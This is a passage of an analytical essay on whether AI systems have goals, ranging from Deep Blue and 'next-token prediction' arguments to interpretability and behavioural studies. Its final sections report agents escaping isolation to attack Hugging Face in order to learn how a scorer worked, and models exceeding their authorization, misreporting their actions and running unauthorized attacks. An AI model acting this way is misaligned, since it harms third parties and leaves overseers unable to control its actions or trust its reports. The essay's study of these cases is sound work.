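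Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same games. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue as "a wonderful and extremely human move". Herbert Simon, who had helped design an early chess program, told the New York Times that Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognize and discard useless lines of play. Simon knew how chess programs worked, so understanding a mechanism doesn't always make it look mindless. The philosopher John Searle called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" and compared it to a pocket calculator. But his main objection was that intelligence requires consciousness, so he would presumably have said the same about a program that worked differently.

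In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed with many of the sceptics that the program was unintelligent, but his reason was that it could do only one thing. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the argument that it was unintelligent because it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into smaller steps that are not intelligent themselves, just as a single neuron isn't intelligent.

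McDermott asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. She isn't aware of the comparisons, so the right move seems to come to her in a flash, and people call it insight. If a computer makes the same comparisons, anyone can inspect the list and see how laborious the work is. People would then be calling the grandmaster insightful and the computer blind because they can see how the computer finds its move but not how she finds hers.

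Hofstadter said that a program can play chess without deep thought, just as something can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. They agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result, like flying, or one way of getting it, like flapping. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a blog post, describes a friend who was impressed by language models but sure that they are not intelligent. It argues that ordinary usage settles what such words mean. If so, people can restrict the word "thinking", as Shannon foresaw, but they learn nothing new about the machine by doing so.

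### The case that chess was a poor test

People often conflate two claims when they describe the AI effect. The first is that people think less of an achievement once they know how it is done. The second is that the task was always a poor test of intelligence, and the machine's success showed this. If the second claim is true, people who now think less of chess as a test of intelligence are correcting a mistake rather than showing a bias.

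A task is a good test of general intelligence only if a machine without general intelligence would probably fail it. Before Deep Blue, people could judge whether chess was a good test only from human players, and every strong human player could also hold a conversation and find the way home. Suppose someone in 1979 gave a machine with general intelligence a 0.9 probability of beating the world champion, and a machine without it a 0.01 probability. A win would then be 90 times as probable if the machine had general intelligence. But if fast search gives a narrow machine the same 0.9 probability, the ratio falls to 1 and a win is not evidence of general intelligence.

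Davis, writing after the 1996 match, noted that Deep Blue could only produce an excellent next move. It could not explain what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis concluded that events had disproved Hofstadter's prediction but not his larger view, that intelligence depends on being able to step outside a problem and think about it. He argued that Kasparov had won in 1996 by doing this to find the program's weaknesses.

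This argument is strong, and it seems right about chess. It also shows when learning how a machine works should lower someone's opinion of its success. Deep Blue's reliance on search specialized for chess is relevant, because that method gives no reason to expect other abilities. But it doesn't matter that Deep Blue worked by simple steps, since any machine does, and so does any brain if McDermott is right.

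The argument's weakness is that anyone can use it after every success. It is more convincing when people say in advance what would change their minds. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked in 1996 what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game go, which the program AlphaGo later mastered. Hofstadter named music and literature of artistic quality, and said he would find it terrible if a computer created them. A machine could meet that standard, although people can disagree about whether one has.

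Neither claim has much to do with goals. Someone who decided in 1997 that Deep Blue did not think would still have predicted its moves best by assuming that it was trying to win. McDermott noted that chess masters could easily understand a log of its computations, and that the IBM team refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match. The AI effect makes people underestimate how goal-directed a machine is only if they also infer that a machine that doesn't think has no goals.

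### Experiments on reading about AI and seeing its art

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) tested part of Tesler's idea in five studies with 5,111 people. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of these, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as holding beliefs, having desires and having a personality, are distinctive to humans. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the distinctive ones.

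About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further studies tested whether the effect came from treating something non-human as human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

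Santoro and Monin also expected people to rate the attributes shared with machines as less essential, but people did not. This counts against the simplest reading of Tesler, which implies that people should stop treating logic as part of being human once machines can use it. Instead, people seem to have put more weight on the attributes that machines don't share. But these ratings measured what people think makes someone human, not whether they think a task needs intelligence. A person could consider logic essential to humanity and still think that a computer's logic is mere calculation.

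Santoro and Monin note in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They leave open whether people who now use them daily still react this way.

*Moving the Goal Posts* reports a similar shift in how people judge human-made art. After the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit art forums and critics writing for Artnet gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI. Tastes can change for many reasons, so the paper also includes a preregistered experiment. Compared with participants who saw only human-made sculptures, those who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI. This is better evidence that the AI-made work caused the shift. The shift may still be partly a contrast effect, since seeing a sculpture with no human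 sculptor could remind people of what a sculptor contributes.

Neither project varied what people knew about how the AI works, so neither tests Brooks's claim. In Santoro and Monin's last study, merely mentioning progress was enough to produce this kind of shift, which suggests that an explanation isn't needed, but the study doesn't show what an explanation would add. To test Brooks's claim, researchers could tell all participants that a program had solved a hard problem, explain the method to only half of them, and ask everyone how much intelligence the problem requires. They would also have to vary whether the method works on other problems, because learning that it doesn't is a good reason to be less impressed.

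### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

A dispute in September 2026 raised the same questions about a much more general system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but earlier in the year leading models had solved almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%.

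ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the new model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can remember.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between requests | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed |
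| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score at the lowest reasoning setting ("none") | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The comparison that spread online set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and so should be compared with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations made a large difference.

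The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. But the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. In that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, and reported that it had been wrong.

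Some people took the result to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are narrow, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

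ARC Prize's position looks like sound caution. It said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't invent the restriction to exclude Astra. Its objection is about breadth, like McDermott's objection to Deep Blue. But its approach partly resembles Tesler's remark, because it designs each new benchmark around what current AI still can't do, and a machine that passes every existing test can still face a new one. This is reasonable as long as only the tests change and the definition of AGI stays the same.

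Marcus's position is harder to judge. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts because he helped write one definition of AGI and then used ten requirements from a bet, some of which seem closer to tests of superintelligence. If he wrote those requirements before Astra's result, he did not design them to exclude it. But choosing between the two standards after seeing the result could still let him avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

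ARC Prize and Marcus both responded favorably to how Astra works, rather than dismissing the model because of it. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a symbolic shorthand, and presented this as a strength. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had promoted for years. To him, at least, the mechanism made the achievement more impressive, perhaps because he already associated it with intelligence.

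Someone who refuses to call Astra AGI can still credit it with goals. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out what to aim for and plan how to get there, and Astra did both in nearly every game when it could keep its reasoning. A sceptic can accept that result and still doubt that the ability extends beyond the games.

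## The argument that a language model only predicts the next token

Some people would deny that Astra has goals however well it plays, because it is a language model and language models only predict the next token. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. So everything a language model does is next-token prediction.
3. A system that only predicts the next token has no goals.
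4. Therefore, a language model has no goals.

Developers do train language models to predict tokens, although they later train them by reward as well, and a model's output is always a set of probabilities for the next token. The problem with the argument is the word "only". A pianist does nothing to a piano except press its keys and pedals, but she may still be playing a sonata. To conclude that a model has no goals because it was trained to predict tokens, someone has to show either that a system can't pursue a goal by predicting tokens, or that goals add nothing to an explanation of what it does.

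### What deflationists claim

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues for describing language models carefully, claims that everything a model does is next-token prediction. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as saying it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He adds that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has never seen. His claim is about how to describe a model, not how much it can do, and it doesn't imply that the model has no goals.

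The linguist Emily Bender makes a different argument, which *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses. In 2020, she and Alexander Koller argued that language models learn the form of language but not its meaning, and so don't understand what they write. Similarly, someone who had memorized which words follow which in thousands of Finnish weather reports could write a convincing report without knowing which word means "rain".

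In 2021, Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not based on "communicative intent" or on any model of the world or the reader. Their reason was that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. If they are right, a chatbot that answers a question doesn't have the goal of informing anyone.

Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that this differs from calling them next-token predictors, because parrots mimic sounds without predicting words, and a system that predicts words might, in principle, understand them.

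Deflationists also warn that talking about a model's mind leads users to trust the model too much or confuses them about its moral status. The evidence on trust is mixed at best, since viewers of the companion video trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did. Even if mentalistic wording misleads users, that would be a reason to avoid such wording but wouldn't show that models have no goals. Deflationary wording could mislead people too. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note that if everyone believed AI systems were just next-token predictors, people would find it hard to see how these systems could threaten humanity.

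### Why stop at tokens?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that a language model predicts tokens by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so someone who wants the most basic description of it should say that it just crunches numbers and doesn't even predict words. They think nobody is tempted to say this because training adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions, and it makes sense to describe a system by what its developers optimized it to do. But developers then optimize the model to answer questions and give advice, so the same principle supports calling it a question answerer.

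One response to this argument compares language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds to make it a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its maker designed it to displace water and doesn't seem to have changed the formula to make it lubricate better. On this view, WD-40 is still just a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers changed the models themselves to suit their new use.

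The comparison with Play-Doh shows that predicting tokens is not a model's only function, but something can have a function without having a goal, as Play-Doh does when it serves as a toy. The comparison therefore supports taking Dennett's design stance toward a model, but leaves open whether the intentional stance would predict its behavior any better.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024) describe a more general mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because its workings can also be described at a low level. A pocket calculator only switches currents on and off, but it can still add. The conclusion of such an inference may still be true. A calculator can't speak French, but the fact that it works by switching currents doesn't show that.

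Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also compare the "just next token" view with the idea that evolution is only about genes. They think both views are tempting because explaining how something is built can seem to explain everything about it. But biologists who know how DNA copies itself still need to know how whole organisms deal with their surroundings, since that affects which genes get copied. Similarly, knowing that a model assembles a paragraph one token at a time doesn't explain why the paragraph makes sense.

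Natural selection favored whatever got genes copied, and one result was hunger. A fox looks for food, not for ways to copy its genes. What a process selects for therefore doesn't determine what the resulting system pursues. But natural selection also produced moss, which has no desires, so the comparison with evolution doesn't show that training a model on prediction gives it goals.

### Does prediction leave room for a goal?

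Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues divide arguments that use a model's causal history into those that try to show that a mental state is unnecessary to explain its behavior and those that try to show that the mental state is impossible. Either kind can appeal to the model's training or to how it works. Their examples concern consciousness, pain, belief and understanding, but similar arguments apply to goals:

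| | Goals are unnecessary | Goals are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Because of its training | The model learned from text by people who had goals, which is enough to explain why its own text seems purposeful. | Goals come from a history of having needs, and the model has only a history of predicting text. |
| Because of how it works | The model calculates a probability for each token, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. | Only a living body can have goals, and the model is a set of calculations. |

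Arguments that language models cannot have goals depend on claims about what a goal requires. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues respond to the parallel argument about consciousness by saying that scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body. The claim that goal-directedness requires a living body seems wrong, because a chess program meets the predictive standard without one.

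A mechanistic explanation makes a mental state unnecessary only if it competes with the mentalistic one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Most people don't think that explaining someone's behavior by their neurons rules out explaining it by their wishes. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out a model's goals therefore has to conclude that neurons rule out people's goals too, or explain why the two cases differ.

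Training a model to predict text doesn't clearly rule out its having mental abilities. Completing "2 + 2 =" is both next-token prediction and arithmetic. Similarly, predicting the next move in a recorded chess game means working out what a player trying to win would do. A model could learn to do this badly or by a shortcut, but the prediction task doesn't prevent it from learning to do it well.

Next-token prediction sometimes competes with feelings or goals as an explanation of what a model writes. People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing will probably produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. Likewise, the sentence "I want to help you" is little evidence that a chatbot wants anything, because imitation is enough to explain it. Imitation may be a less complete explanation when an agent spends an hour getting around unfamiliar obstacles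 to finish a repair.

The second test is whether the mechanistic explanation is better. It is simpler, because it involves no mental states. But Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues object that it hardly helps anyone predict what a model will do. Someone can say afterwards that the model predicted tokens, whatever it wrote, just as they can describe anything a person does as matter in motion.

Bayes' rule makes the objection more precise. Let *G* be the hypothesis that a language model pursues a goal, and *N* the fact that it produces its output by next-token prediction. Then

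$$\frac{P(G \mid N)}{P(\neg G \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid G)}{P(N \mid \neg G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

Every language model of this kind predicts tokens, whether or not it pursues a goal, so the probability that it predicts tokens is 1 in either case. For people who already know that a system is a language model, this fact doesn't change the odds that it pursues a goal, and repeating it can't settle an argument about the system's goals. The fact can be evidence for someone who didn't know that they were dealing with a language model. A customer who thought she was chatting with a human employee, for example, has good reason to change her mind about what the "employee" wants.

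### When a model fails an easy variation

Deflationists can also argue from a model's failures. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will suspect that she has memorized the answers.

Language models have made similar mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the man's son says, "That boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died.

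People make such mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah, but few would conclude from this that they can't reason. A failure can also have little to do with reasoning. Models have struggled to count the letter *r* in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters.

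A failure is evidence against an ability only if lacking the ability explains the failure better than the alternatives do. Arguing from failures is still better than pointing to next-token prediction, because the same test could have produced evidence for the ability. For example, two agents might both predict tokens, but one repairs a program only when its files have familiar names, while the other succeeds whatever the names are. An observer has a reason to doubt that the first agent is trying to make the program work, and a reason to believe that the second is.

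### Looking for a plan inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it prepares for words it hasn't yet written. Rhyming couplets are a useful test because the second line has to make sense and end with the right sound. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, with little forethought until the end.

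In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, writes a rhyming couplet. They found that internal features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated others there, the second line ended differently. Making the same change at other points had no effect.

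Gurnee and colleagues (2026) continued this work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers wanted to find out which words a given list of numbers makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

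$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier list changes the final one, and the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts. They could then multiply a list by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and convert the result into words as the model does at its last layer, which gives a ranking of the words the model is poised to write. They could also edit the list, swapping the part that stands for one word for the part that stands for another.

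Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". The word "fight" already ranked highly at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one.

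The same method revealed reasoning steps that the model did not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these replacements produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

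Another test came closer to a decision about how to act. The model received a record of its past choices between A and B, the latest being A, and a statement that the outcome had made it either "happy" or "sad". Words such as "repeat" ranked highly in the model's internal state after "happy", and words such as "switch" did after "sad". Swapping the two states reversed the model's next choice in both cases.

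Gurnee and colleagues call this set of internal states a workspace because many processes in the model can use its contents. They found it even in a model that had completed only pretraining, and concluded that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce it. This is direct evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a tendency to choose likely words one at a time.

### How far the evidence for planning goes

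Anthropic makes the models these researchers studied, so independent checks are important. The company published some in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda, leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He and his students reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. But they failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, which Nanda thinks could be because his team made mistakes in their version or because Qwen is a weaker model.

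Results from studies of other models are mixed. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition of planning, in which an internal state must cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this definition in simple cases, such as when an internal state for "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

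In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, more clearly in larger ones. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers could change the rhyme in many models by adding a signal to the models' internal states. These results are compatible, because a model may respond to an added signal without normally using one of its own. Therefore, only some language models seem to plan rhymes.

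### What a mechanism can show about goals

A mechanism supports an attribution of intention if the intention acts through it, as an intention can act through a burst of activity in the motor cortex. To support the claim that a model is working toward an outcome, researchers would need to find an internal state that represents the outcome before it happens, and show that changing this state changes the steps leading to the outcome. The experiment with "fight" and "light" did both on a very small scale. The couplet alone couldn't have shown this, because a model that didn't look for a rhyme until the last word might have produced the same lines.

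The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue in their commentary that looking inside a model can help settle whether it is a mere parrot. They mention a language model that learned chess only from written records of games, yet contained a detailed map of the board and an estimate of its opponent's skill. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems have no model of the world, though the example only covers chess.

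A deflationist can correctly reply that planning a rhyme is still next-token prediction, since a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict the rest of the line better. But the deflationist then has to give up the argument's third premise, because if predicting well can involve planning, calling a system a next-token predictor doesn't imply that it has no plans.

A better reply is that a planned word is not much of a goal. The edit in the couplet affected a few words, and the experiment did not test whether the model would find another way to reach the same ending if the first were blocked. The findings therefore undermine the argument that prediction excludes planning, but they are weak evidence about whether an agent pursues a goal, such as producing a working program, for an hour.

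Deflationists can also object to words such as "plan" and "workspace". A researcher could instead describe the "plan" as a pattern of numbers that makes "light" more likely later in the line. But as Dennett observed about the chess computer, someone who prefers the neutral terms will make the same predictions. The choice of words matters more for claims about experience or responsibility. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the workspace involves subjective experience.

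None of this shows that a chatbot intends to communicate. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues think models plausibly learn to represent what people want when developers train them on human preferences. If so, Bender and her colleagues were wrong to say that models don't represent the reader's mind. But a model could represent a reader's wishes without trying to tell the reader anything.

### What survives of the argument

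Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", which allows people to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense. For example, a desire might be any internal state that represents an outcome and affects behavior in the way desires usually do. They don't conclude that models have minds like ours, and they recommend more caution about consciousness and moral agency, which seem to require much more.

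Part of their case is that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to language models. They treat this as evidence about what words like "belief" mean, though further evidence could overturn it. These attributions are weak evidence about the models themselves, since even a short video can change them.

"Next-token predictor" is an accurate but incomplete description of a language model. Because it is incomplete, it is a bad reason to deny that models have goals, but this gives no reason to think that any particular model has one. The description applies equally to an agent that gives up after its first repair fails and to one that tries four more, so they can be told apart only by their behavior.

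## What the behavior of current AI systems shows about goals

If a system is pursuing a goal, knowing that goal should let an observer predict its choices better than by guessing at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, taken from Dennett, into a numerical measure.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

Their example is a mouse that finds cheese to its left or right, each equally often, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't specify how reliably it gets any. MacDermott and colleagues therefore compare it with a range of imaginary mice, from one that ignores the cheese to one that never misses it. An imaginary mouse takes action *a* with probability

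$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

Here *U*(*a*) is how well the action achieves the goal (1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it), and β is how strongly the mouse's choices depend on the goal. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. The goal-directedness score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary mouse predicts the real one than chance does. For a choice between *n* options, it is

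$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The best-fitting mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. It gives the real mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So would a mouse that always avoided it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

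In simulations of an agent crossing a small grid, the score fell as the agent's moves became more random. When the researchers enlarged the target, the score also fell for agents that moved perfectly, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

The score depends on which goals the observer thinks to test, so it can be misleadingly low if a system pursues a goal nobody tested. It can also be trivially high, because any system that always responds to a situation in the same way is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. A more useful test would score an agent against something its text affects, such as whether a program runs.

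Another limitation is that the measure compares a goal's predictions only with chance. A thermostat can therefore get the maximum score, even though its design predicts its behavior at least as well as a goal does. This matters less for a language model agent, because nobody can summarize its billions of weights in a rule as short as the thermostat's.

### Ability and effort

A mouse might also miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to achieve a goal it has been given, and measure it as

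$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>able</sub> is the result the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm if it fully used its measuring skills. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

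All the tasks took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks. In one, the model built a two-block tower after taking measurements that were typically off by about 10%. In another, it knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The last task combined all of these demands.

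To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers tested it on the separate steps, such as measuring one block or building a specified tower. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every step as well as it had in those tests.

Most of the eight models performed below their abilities on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. The length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance.

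The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable tendency. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it performed below its ability.

These results show that people can also attribute too much goal-directedness to a model. An observer who assumed that a model would do all it could to build the tallest tower would have overestimated how often it measured the blocks. However, the results are from models available in spring 2025. The researchers left out models designed to reason at length because those models often made up the environment's responses. The study also tested only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal its developers trained into it, such as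 finishing quickly.

### An agent and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time toward a goal. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. But it did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so its success did not depend on a familiar layout.

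When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a key, the agent collected the key 67% of the time.

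The goal in the prompt doesn't explain these detours. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the best forecast of its behavior would use both the goal and facts about its training text.

Some of the agent's other mistakes may be consistent with pursuing the goal, just as a person who walks the wrong way because she has misread a map is still trying to reach her destination. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the rough map that the researchers decoded from its internal states.

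### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

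Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already found a way to work out the answers within hours, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face to steal them. According to METR, they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would reject an answer if they had obtained it improperly, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning.

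This explanation has the form Dennett described. The agents' goal was a passing score, and their belief about the scorer made the attack seem useful. The belief was false, since OpenAI had not set up the check the agents were worried about. An observer who knew only the real rules would therefore have expected them to submit their answers and stop.

The goal of passing their own tasks doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, though. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, although agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain the inclination.

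The 90% figure applies only to agents already in contact with the group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum discussion of the findings, quotes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious.

METR's account of the motives is plausible but uncertain. The investigators had six days to analyze over a thousand very long records, so they relied on AI agents for much of the work. They found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, which could make its behavior look more purposeful than it was. A model's written reasoning is also only indirect evidence of its motives, because it may write a reason that did not lead to its action.

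### A model that exceeded its authority

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking with the user, and it did not always report accurately what it had done.

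The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI calls stopping early "model laziness", and it resembles what Everitt and colleagues saw when models measured too few blocks. Jain described how hard it is to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. An agent that oversteps its limits to finish a job may therefore be strongly goal-directed toward the user's task without having a goal of its own.

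These reports don't give a rate, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured one for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently if it recognized the simulation.

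### What a token-level description would predict

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 all predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why their rates of unauthorized attacks differed so much. Knowing only that all three pursue goals wouldn't explain the difference either. To tell the models apart, an observer needs to know which outcomes each one pursues, how persistently it pursues them, and how much weight it gives to its instructions.

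Someone who thinks the agents in the Hugging Face case had no goals because they work by predicting the next token would probably expect an agent with an impossible task to write a plausible wrong answer or give up. That person would have little reason to expect hundreds of agents to spend days investigating a scorer.

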